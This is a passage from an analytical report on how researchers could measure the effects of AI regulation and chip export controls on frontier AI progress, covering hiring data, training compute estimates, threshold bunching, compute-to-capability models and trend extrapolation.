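Investors may also care little about the AI Act. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck) covers 526 AI announcements by large European companies. Share prices fell by 0.176% on average over three days, and mentioning the Act made no significant difference. Most of these companies use AI rather than develop frontier models.

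### Tracking researchers

Job postings are the hiring data available soonest. Their text shows whether a company wants a machine learning researcher or a compliance officer, a distinction that is essential for studying the effects of regulation. But one posting can represent ten jobs or none, and frontier developers often recruit senior researchers by approaching them directly.

Professional profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, record actual moves between employers and countries, but people update them late, and LinkedIn has no service in mainland China. Author affiliations on research papers go back decades and cover China well, but a researcher who joins a company that publishes little disappears from the data and can seem to have left the field.

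Recent figures show that much besides regulation affects where researchers work. Rogelberg, reporting on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, writes that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the past year. For every 100 who moved in 2017, that means about 55 moved in the second most recent year and 11 in the most recent. Delays in recording moves may exaggerate the latest drop, and more scholars still arrive than leave.

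AI regulation is an unlikely cause, since the United States regulated AI lightly throughout. Immigration policy is a better candidate. In September 2025 President Trump set a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire foreign specialists. The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models had begun the month before, so a study comparing European and American hiring around that time would capture the effects of both policies.

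Suppose the Act eliminates 30 research jobs in Europe, while the visa fee leads 50 researchers who would have moved to America to take jobs in Europe instead. Europe then has 20 more researchers than it would have had, and the United States has 50 fewer. Difference-in-differences gives +70, so the Act appears to have created jobs.

Another problem is that when pay rises fast, spending and headcount can move in opposite directions. *Innovation Policy and Inventors’ Productivity* (Liu, Moshirian and colleagues) mentions reports from 2025 that Meta offered individual researchers packages of $100 million or more. A developer that employs 100 researchers at $300,000 each spends $30 million. If pay rises by half and it keeps only 80 of them, it spends $36 million, which is 20% more money for 20% fewer researchers. If the 20 who left were its best, the fall in headcount understates the loss. A study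 should therefore look at both measures and, where possible, follow the same people over time.

### Support policies and inventors' output

Liu and colleagues followed individual inventors to see how national AI policies affected their output. They used about 1.6 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019 and 188 policies meant to support AI. They compared inventors in countries that had adopted at least one such policy with inventors in countries that had not yet done so. The United States moved into the first group with the National Robotics Initiative of 2011.

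After a country's first policy, its inventors filed 9.1% fewer AI patents relative to the comparison group. When each patent is weighted by how often later patents cited it, their output was 37.6% lower. Inventors in both groups became more productive over the period, but those in countries with a policy improved more slowly.

Liu and colleagues argue that the surprising fall in output came about because support encouraged inventors to take on riskier projects, which take longer and fail more often. They found that inventors did turn to more novel work, and that novel patents were more likely to receive no citations but also more likely to be in the top 1% by citations. If they are right, output per researcher can fall even when a change speeds up progress in the long run.

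The study's result is somewhat less likely to be false because the two groups followed similar trends before the policies, and the policies had little measurable effect on patents outside AI. But countries where the number of AI inventors was already falling were more likely to introduce a policy, and whatever caused that fall may also have held back the inventors who remained.

One of the study's four policy categories, guidance and regulation, was also associated with a significant fall in output. Liu and colleagues suggest that compliance burdens may deter novel research. But the category includes technical standards, ethics boards and rules on labour mobility. Financial support was associated with a significant fall too, so if the first result shows that regulation harms research, the second shows that research grants do as well. The patents also predate all the AI laws discussed here.

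### From start-ups to frontier developers

Most AI start-ups build products on models that other companies train, so a rule that discourages someone from founding a company that screens job applicants may not slow the next frontier model. GDPR's effects on venture funding were strongest for young companies, and compliance is a smaller burden for large ones, so applying a percentage loss among start-ups to Google or OpenAI would probably overstate the effect. Start-up data could also understate the effect of the AI Act's stricter duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Hardly any start-up trains such a model, so the data would show no effect even if those duties slowed every frontier developer.

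Start-up data are more relevant to whether new frontier developers appear. Mistral's founders started the company in April 2023, two years after the Commission proposed the AI Act, and raised €105 million within about two months. In a count of start-ups, Mistral has the same weight as any other. A rule that prevented a tenth of start-ups would probably have less than a 10% chance of preventing the one that would have reached the frontier, because founders who can raise €105 million that quickly are harder to deter than most.

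Hiring data can get closer to the frontier, because the technical reports for several leading models list the people who worked on them. A researcher could use profiles and later papers to see whether those people left a regulated developer, changed countries or moved to compliance work after a rule took effect. The sample would be hundreds or thousands of people instead of ten companies, but they would still have only about ten employers, and a single decision to close a team can make dozens of them move.

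## Using the training compute of notable models

Training compute is a more direct input to a frontier model than funding or headcount, and both the EU and California use it to decide which models their strictest rules cover. The largest public database of training compute, described in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, covered more than 3,700 models in November 2026. A rule could affect these data if developers keep their models just below a legal threshold or if their compute grows more slowly. To estimate the loss of capability in either case, a researcher also needs to know how capabilities depend on compute.

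### Who is in the data

Studies usually use the part of the database that covers notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it achieved state-of-the-art results, has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, or was historically important. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million and at least 1% as much as that of the most expensive model so far. Staff can add others at their discretion. They usually record the largest version in a family of models. They add famous models within days but sometimes take months to add others.

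The counts therefore change over time. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones for 2025, based on a copy of the data from February 2026. The chapter's web page gives 59 and 35.

Epoch AI's *Overview* defines a narrower group, frontier models, as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out. This group is unsuitable for measuring a rule's effect on compute. If a rule leads a developer to train a smaller model, that model may drop out of the top ten, and the average of the remaining models will hide the reduction. It is safer to choose the developers before the rule and follow all their main models.

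### Estimating compute that developers don't disclose

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods for models whose developers have not published their training compute. If the size of the model and of its training data are public, Epoch AI counts the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to learn from the result. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI lists the total as 3.4 × 10²⁴.

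The second method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice, typically 30% to 50%. OpenAI's ImageGPT needed the equivalent of 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, which can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 30% of that speed, the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

When hardly any details about a model are public, Epoch AI estimates its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two. They are just as unsuitable for studying regulation, because a rule that made a model worse by restricting its training data would lower the model's estimated compute even if its real compute stayed the same.

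Epoch AI grades each model's figures, and each grade corresponds to a 90% confidence interval. The examples come from its table of American and Chinese models.

| Grade | Error in either direction | Example | Estimate (FLOP) | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
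| Speculative | Factor of 31 | GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁷ |

The grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter and data estimates, so the compute estimate can be more accurate than the grade implies. Still, all three intervals include the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why missing data matter more each year

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameters, dataset size or training time of several of their largest models. Epoch AI needs those figures for its two better methods for estimating compute. It lists no compute estimate for many recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

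*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Only nine questions stayed the same and some became stricter, so part of the fall is due to changes to the questions. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

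The missing models are often the largest, so leaving them out distorts the results more than leaving out a random sample would. Suppose five developers train models with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 units of compute, an average of 4. A year later all five have doubled their compute, but the largest has stopped disclosing it. The average of the other four is 5, so compute appears to have grown by 25% instead of 100%. If a law took effect that year, a researcher might wrongly conclude that it slowed growth.

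A law can also cause compute data to be missing, because a developer whose model is near a legal threshold has a reason not to publish a figure that regulators could use against it. Transparency laws might lead developers to disclose more, but so far there is little sign of this for compute. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. A study should report the share of models with a compute estimate in each year and check whether its result holds for the developers that disclosed compute throughout.

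### Bunching below a legal threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that the AI Act's stricter duties begin at 10²⁵ operations because Article 51(2) presumes that general-purpose models trained with more compute than that pose systemic risk. If some developers use slightly less compute to avoid those duties, unusually many models should fall just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching, and they developed the method of measuring it to study taxes, because people who can adjust their income often report slightly less than the amount at which a higher rate begins.

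The researcher sorts models into bins by the logarithm of their compute and fits a smooth curve to the bins far from the threshold. Extending the curve to the bins near the threshold gives the number of models expected there without the law. The excess mass is

B = Σⱼ (cⱼ − ĉⱼ)

where cⱼ is the actual number of models in bin j, ĉⱼ is the expected number, and the sum covers the bins just below the threshold. Dividing B by the expected number in those bins makes results comparable across thresholds.

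In this invented example for the EU, the researcher fits a straight line to the first two bins and the last one.

| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Expected models | Actual models | Average count with estimation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5–4.0 | 14 | 14 | 14.5 |
| 4.0–6.3 | 12 | 12 | 12.8 |
| 6.3–10 | 10 | 17 | 10.4 |
| 10–16 | 8 | 2 | 7.7 |
| 16–25 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 25–40 | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |

The excess mass is 17 − 10 = 7 models, or 70% of the expected number. Seven models are also missing above the threshold, as we would expect if developers had shrunk them. If the number above the threshold fell with no excess just below it, that would suggest that developers had cancelled models or cut their compute much further.

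The last column shows the result when the researcher has only estimates of compute, assuming a standard error of a factor of two, which is about what Epoch AI's best grade implies. Many of the 17 models then end up in neighbouring bins, and the excess shrinks from 7 models to about 0.4. Chance alone typically changes a count of 10 by about 3, so the researcher could not detect the bunching.

The AI Act also defines training compute differently from Epoch AI. The Act counts all computation that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, while Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately. A model could therefore be above the legal threshold but appear below it in Epoch AI's data.

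There are still few models near California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. As the frontier moves past a threshold, more models come near it, but Epoch AI notes that smaller models are then less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. The data would therefore undercount models below the threshold, which could hide any bunching there.

Models can also bunch below a threshold for reasons other than regulation. Epoch AI's table has more than a dozen models from 2025 with between 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third to half of the EU threshold. Most are Chinese, and chip shortages may explain their size better than European law does. Several are versions of the same DeepSeek model. Nearly all are open-weight, which makes their compute easier to estimate than that of larger closed models. To check for such causes, a researcher can run placebo tests at amounts of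 compute with no legal significance, and at 10²⁵ for the years before anyone had proposed that threshold.

Bunching is much easier to see when products have published specifications. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives the example of Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips, which Nvidia weakened so it could sell them in China under American export controls. The October 2022 rules covered powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The H100 could exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, and the H800 at only 400.

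### Less compute without less capability

Even clear bunching would not show that a law had made models less capable, because developers can build capable models with weaker chips or less compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, and newer models trained with well under 10²⁵ operations score higher on the ECI than much larger older ones.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
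| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched Grok 3 with about a seventieth of the compute, according to these estimates. GPT-5 also used far less compute than the growth between earlier GPT models would suggest. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that previous GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, but Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5 is about three times its estimate for GPT-4.

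Better training methods and the use of more computation when a model answers a question explain much of this. Small models can also learn from the outputs of large ones. A developer that stays below a threshold can use all of these techniques, but so can one that exceeds it, and a larger model trained with the same methods would usually be better. The effect of a threshold is the difference in capability between the two developers' models, which we can't measure by comparing models of different ages.

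### A model of time horizons and compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a way to convert lost compute into lost progress. They start with two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is training compute, and A measures how good the training algorithms are. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C, so capability depends on A times C. In the second equation, E is the compute developers use for experiments. More experiments make the algorithms improve faster (λ is positive), but each percentage gain becomes harder as the algorithms get better (β is positive).

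The growth rate of the time horizon is then

g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

where g stands for a yearly growth rate in logarithms and γ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so g_A = (λ/β)g_E. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the result is

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

If γ stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. About half of that loss comes from training with less compute, and the rest from slower improvement in algorithms.

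To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used models that differ in compute but not in algorithms: Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which each come in several sizes. They measured the time horizons of the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. If γ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of compute should give a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

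A single slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for differences in level between model families and benchmarks. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of data, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute. Correcting for this raised the share to 94.9%. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the compute makes the time horizon about 37% longer if the algorithms stay the same.

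In the bunching example, most of the developers that moved below the threshold cut their compute by about 37%. Given this slope, their models' time horizons would be about 19% shorter, which is equivalent to about a month of progress at the current doubling time of 3.6 months.

For a rule that slows the growth of compute, the model gives an even simpler answer. If the rule cuts growth by 10% for 24 months, the time horizon also grows 10% more slowly. After 24 months it has made only 21.6 months' worth of progress, so the delay is

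0.10 × 24 = 2.4 months

If compute then returns to its old growth rate, the developer stays 2.4 months behind. At the current doubling time, its time horizon is about 37% shorter than it would have been.

A 10% cut in the growth rate of compute reduces compute by a larger share each year. If compute would have tripled every year, it would have been 9 times as large after two years. With 10% slower growth, it is 7.2 times as large, or 20% less. If a rule instead cut a developer's compute by 10% once, without changing its growth rate, the delay would be only a little over a month. The model also leaves out the time needed to train and release an AI system, so either delay would become visible later.

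### Does compute limit progress?

The Llama and Qwen results support only part of this model, because they show how capability depends on training compute when algorithms are fixed, but not whether more experimental compute produces better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it does, and that researchers' work doesn't limit progress. They note that compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. But staff and spending also grew quickly in those years, so the trends alone can't show that compute caused the growth in time horizons.

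Recent data fit the model less well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With the values Whitfill and colleagues use in an appendix (γ = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95), fourfold yearly growth would make time horizons double about every 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. For time horizons to double every 3.6 months, compute would have to grow almost 14-fold a year.

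Compute has not grown nearly that fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers might have moved computing power from serving customers to research, but that could hardly account for the whole difference. Something else probably sped up too, such as research done by AI.

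In the same appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the model. They use an estimate that labour has about twice the weight of experimental compute in improving OpenAI's algorithms, and assume that the company's staff grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

The table applies their formula to the 10% cut in compute growth, assuming that compute would otherwise quadruple each year. The last row is a guess at what might happen if AI did much more of the research.

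| Assumption about research labour | Fall in time-horizon growth | Delay after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Labour does not matter | 10% | 2.4 months |
| Labour grows 1.6-fold a year | 8.6% | 2.1 months |
| Labour, including AI, grows tenfold a year | 5.5% | 1.3 months |

AI labour may already be growing faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month, though its value in research may have grown more slowly. But AI labour also needs chips, so a rule that reduced a developer's compute would reduce its AI labour too, and the delay would be closer to 2.4 months.

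The choice matters even more for rules that take up researchers' time, as most AI laws do. If a law permanently diverted a tenth of a developer's researchers to compliance work, it would have no effect on capabilities in the version without labour. In the version with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, it would eventually put the developer about 12 days behind.

The other doubtful assumption is that γ will stay constant. The largest models fell slightly below the line, and a curve that allows diminishing returns fits the data better. OpenAI has projected that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that this slowdown would delay models with one-week time horizons by two years if returns are constant and by seven years if they diminish.

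### Export controls on chips

American export controls are a good test case for these methods because they affect compute first. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip.

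Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's own production has not filled the gap, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese manufacturer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The Chinese figures are less certain. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

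Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. This figure combines two estimates. One starts with the indictments and press reports about diverted chips, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

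Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

A researcher who ignored smuggled chips would overstate how much compute the controls had taken away. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's chips have included smuggled ones only since 30 April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, so using an older copy of the data would produce this error. None of the smuggling estimates count chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, a practice American rules generally allow.

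Suppose China would have had 4 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 without the controls. Epoch AI's figures imply that it got about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories. The table converts this shortfall into a delay using the model of Whitfill and colleagues. It assumes that compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the rate Stanford HAI reports for the world's total capacity since 2022. One column assumes that Chinese developers have to discover better algorithms themselves, and the other assumes that they learn of American advances immediately.

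| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Compute lost to the controls | Delay with own algorithms | Delay with shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 70% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 290,000 | 63% | 10 months | 5 months |
| 660,000 | 54% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 1.6 million | 30% | 4 months | 2 months |

The estimates range from two months to a year, without accounting for uncertainty about the 4 million. That number is invented, and a real study would have to estimate it from China's earlier purchases, its companies' budgets and the supply of chips. A higher number would increase every delay in the table.

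### Why the Chinese lag is not the effect of the controls

Without these steps, the gap between American and Chinese models is not a reliable estimate of the effect. Epoch AI measured this gap for each day since 2023 by taking the best Chinese model and calculating how long ago the leading American model had been no better, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which had come out 14 months earlier.

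These figures are from the end of 2025. Newer ones exist for open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 ECI points. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

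The effect of the controls is the actual lag minus the lag there would have been without them. If Chinese developers would have been five months behind anyway, a seven-month lag means the controls delayed them by two months. If they would have been two months ahead, the controls delayed them by nine. The lag could also be seven months if the controls had no effect and Chinese developers had started later or had less money.

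A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the export controls had an effect, because Epoch AI's series begins in January 2023, three months after the first controls. The controls also didn't cut off Chinese companies' access to chips all at once. The companies could buy H800s until the rules changed in October 2023 and H20s after that, and they could keep using the chips they already had. When the United States restricted the H20 in 2025, smuggling increased, and sellers moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months.

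Spillovers are another problem. Chinese developers can learn from American models by distillation and from published research, which keeps the lag short even if the controls have greatly reduced what they could achieve alone. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a sevenfold difference in compute would put China about 20 months behind if developers in each country had to find their own algorithms, but only about 10 months behind if algorithms were shared, which is much closer to the observed lag. National compute totals are only a rough guide to what the leading developers have, but the comparison suggests that China's access to ideas has made up for some of its shortage of chips.

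The lag could also stay the same while both countries slow down, for instance if the controls reduced Nvidia's revenue and delayed its next chip. Measured in months, the lag can shrink just because American progress speeds up. Eight ECI points equaled almost six months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured after April 2024, but only about four months in 2026.

A better study would compare Chinese developers with one another. Some had stockpiled chips or rented computing power abroad before a restriction, while others depended on buying the chips it blocked. If the restriction slowed progress, the developers that hadn't prepared should have fallen behind the others about a year later. There are so few leading Chinese developers that the study could detect only a large effect, and even that could partly reflect better management at the companies that had prepared.

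## Extrapolating the trend that would have held without the rule

When a rule affects every frontier developer, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The EU AI Act comes close to affecting all of them, because nearly all sell in the EU. A worldwide agreement, such as the common limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed, could cover every developer. An exposure design doesn't help either if the rule slows them all by the same amount.

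The researcher then has to compare developers with their own past, usually by extending the earlier trend beyond the date of the rule and treating the extension as the counterfactual. The researcher can also project progress from the growth of training compute.

### Changes in level and in slope

The standard model is the interrupted time series, which Graham and Nur Akcan used for medical devices:

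Yₜ = a + bt + cAₜ + d(t − t*)Aₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the best ECI score, b is its yearly gain before the rule, and Aₜ switches from 0 to 1 at the treatment date t*. The counterfactual is a + bt, so the estimated effect of the rule is c + d(t − t*).

The coefficient c measures a one-time delay, and d measures a reduction in the rate of progress. Suppose the frontier was gaining 15.5 points a year. A rule that delays every new model by three months lowers the frontier by 15.5 × 0.25 = 3.9 points but doesn't change the slope, so c = −3.9 and d = 0. A rule that slows progress by 10% gives c = 0 and d = −1.55.

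A study that leaves out one of the terms can confuse the two. If a researcher allows only for a change in slope, two years of monthly data on the three-month delay will look like a loss of almost 3 points a year. Extending that line to five years gives a loss of 14 points, when the true loss is still 3.9.

The assumption that b would have stayed the same without the rule has already failed once. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the frontier scores available at the start of September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force. Over the next year, new models scored somewhat higher than the line predicted because developers had introduced reasoning models. A researcher using an interrupted time series would have attributed the difference to the Act. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard case, but a researcher studying the Act would have had to use almost the same one.

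The estimate of b also depends on where the data begin. Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about 13 ECI points a year from data starting in 2023. The rate fell to 10 points a year when they added the sparse data from earlier years. After two years, the counterfactuals based on these two rates are about 6 points apart. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, which favours the later start, but starting later leaves fewer data points for estimating the trend.

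### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The trend need not be a straight line. In April 2026 Epoch AI tested eight curves to see which best predicted AI progress.

| Curve | Form | Rate of progress it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | A straight line with at most one bend | Constant after the bend |
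| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

It fitted them to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems.

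A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict well. Epoch AI therefore used cross-validation, which tests a curve on data not used to fit it. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from later scores. It then added the next score, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this through the rest of the data. It had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months.

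Because a single model could change the ranking, Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with individual scores or short stretches of data left out. It added a curve to the set of best-performing curves if that curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, the reasoning split predicted best. It had a one-time jump when reasoning models arrived and a trend two to three times as steep afterwards. But several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

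On WeirdML, a straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. If a rule mainly affected other skills, the trends on these measures might be a poor counterfactual.

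Epoch AI's test ranked the curves by their forecast errors up to 12 months ahead, but a study of regulation needs longer forecasts. If a rule takes a year to affect new models and the researcher then needs a year of data, the counterfactual has to be accurate two years ahead. Curves that are hard to tell apart over 12 months can be far apart after two years.

### Equal fits and opposite effects

In this invented example, a worldwide rule takes effect just after the year 5 score is recorded. The researcher fits two curves to the scores from the first five years. One is a quadratic, and the other is a line that bends in year 3, when a new training method arrived.

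| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 109 | 113 | 120 | 137 | 157 | 180 |
| Line with a bend | 108.6 | 113.9 | 119.1 | 137.9 | 156.6 | 175.3 |
| Quadratic | 109.2 | 112.2 | 121.2 | 136.2 | 157.2 | 184.2 |

The bent line and the quadratic both have three parameters, and both typically miss the first five scores by about 0.7 points. But for year 6, the bent line predicts 175.3 and the quadratic predicts 184.2. The actual score was 180, so the rule appears to have raised the score by 4.7 points if the researcher uses the bent line, and lowered it by 4.2 if they use the quadratic.

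The usual confidence interval around either estimate would not reveal the problem, because it assumes that the researcher has chosen the right curve. The researcher should report the estimate for every curve that predicted the pre-rule data well. Here those estimates range from −4.2 to +4.7, so even the sign of the effect is uncertain. The researcher should also choose the curves before seeing any data from after the rule.

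### Looking for a break in the trend

A researcher can estimate from the data when the trend changed, instead of assuming that it changed on the date of the rule. Ho and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data, where they knew whether and when progress had accelerated. In one example, they simulated 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over a decade, and scored each model on a quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated the models' capabilities from those scores, as for the ECI, and fitted a line with one bend to the best models. If the slope rose by more than a set factor at the bend, they counted it as an acceleration.

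With a realistic amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most, and increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for further investigation.

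On the real data, it put the break in April 2024, when the pace increased by a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they were looking for. With data from before 2023 included, it put the break in mid-2024 and the increase at a factor of about 1.7.

A modest slowdown is much harder to detect than a doubling of the pace. If the frontier starts gaining 31 points a year instead of 15.5, it is 3.9 points above the old trend after three months. If progress slows by 10%, it takes two and a half years to fall 3.9 points below the trend. A slowdown also produces fewer record-setting models, which leaves the researcher fewer data points for detecting it. In the first few months, a slowdown can look like an ordinary gap between releases.

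### The smallest slowdown a study could find

To see how long a researcher would have to wait, assume that the frontier gained exactly 15.5 points a year before a rule, close to the rate of about 15 that Epoch AI reports since April 2024. After the rule, the researcher records one score a month. Each score differs from the trend by a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, an illustrative figure, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the new slope after n months, in points a year, is

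SE = 12 × 2 / √(n(n² − 1)/12)

The 12 at the front of the formula converts a monthly slope to a yearly one. After a year, n(n² − 1)/12 is 143, so the standard error is 24/√143 = 2.01. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, the change in slope has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points a year, which is 36% of 15.5.

| Data after the rule | n(n² − 1)/12 | Standard error (points a year) | Minimum detectable effect (points a year) | As a share of 15.5 |
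|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 143 | 2.01 | 5.6 | 36% |
| 2 years | 1,150 | 0.71 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 3 years | 3,885 | 0.39 | 1.1 | 7% |

Detecting a 10% slowdown would take almost two and a half years. A one-time delay is easier to detect if the researcher knows that the slope did not change. The average of 12 monthly scores has a standard error of 2/√12 = 0.58 points, so the minimum detectable effect after a year is 1.6 points, or a little over a month of progress.

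Real data would be less informative, because the monthly errors are not independent. The frontier score stays the same until a new model beats it, so one unusually good model can keep the frontier above the trend for months. The researcher also has to estimate the earlier trend, which adds more error. With two years of data on each side of the rule, the combined standard error is √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1.0, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 13% to 18%. The next table accounts for both problems, assuming two years of data before the rule and a correlation of 0.5 between one month's error and the next.

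| Data after the rule | Neither problem | Correlated errors | Uncertain earlier trend | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36% | 52% | 38% | 58% |
| 2 years | 13% | 20% | 18% | 30% |
| 3 years | 7% | 11% | 15% | 24% |

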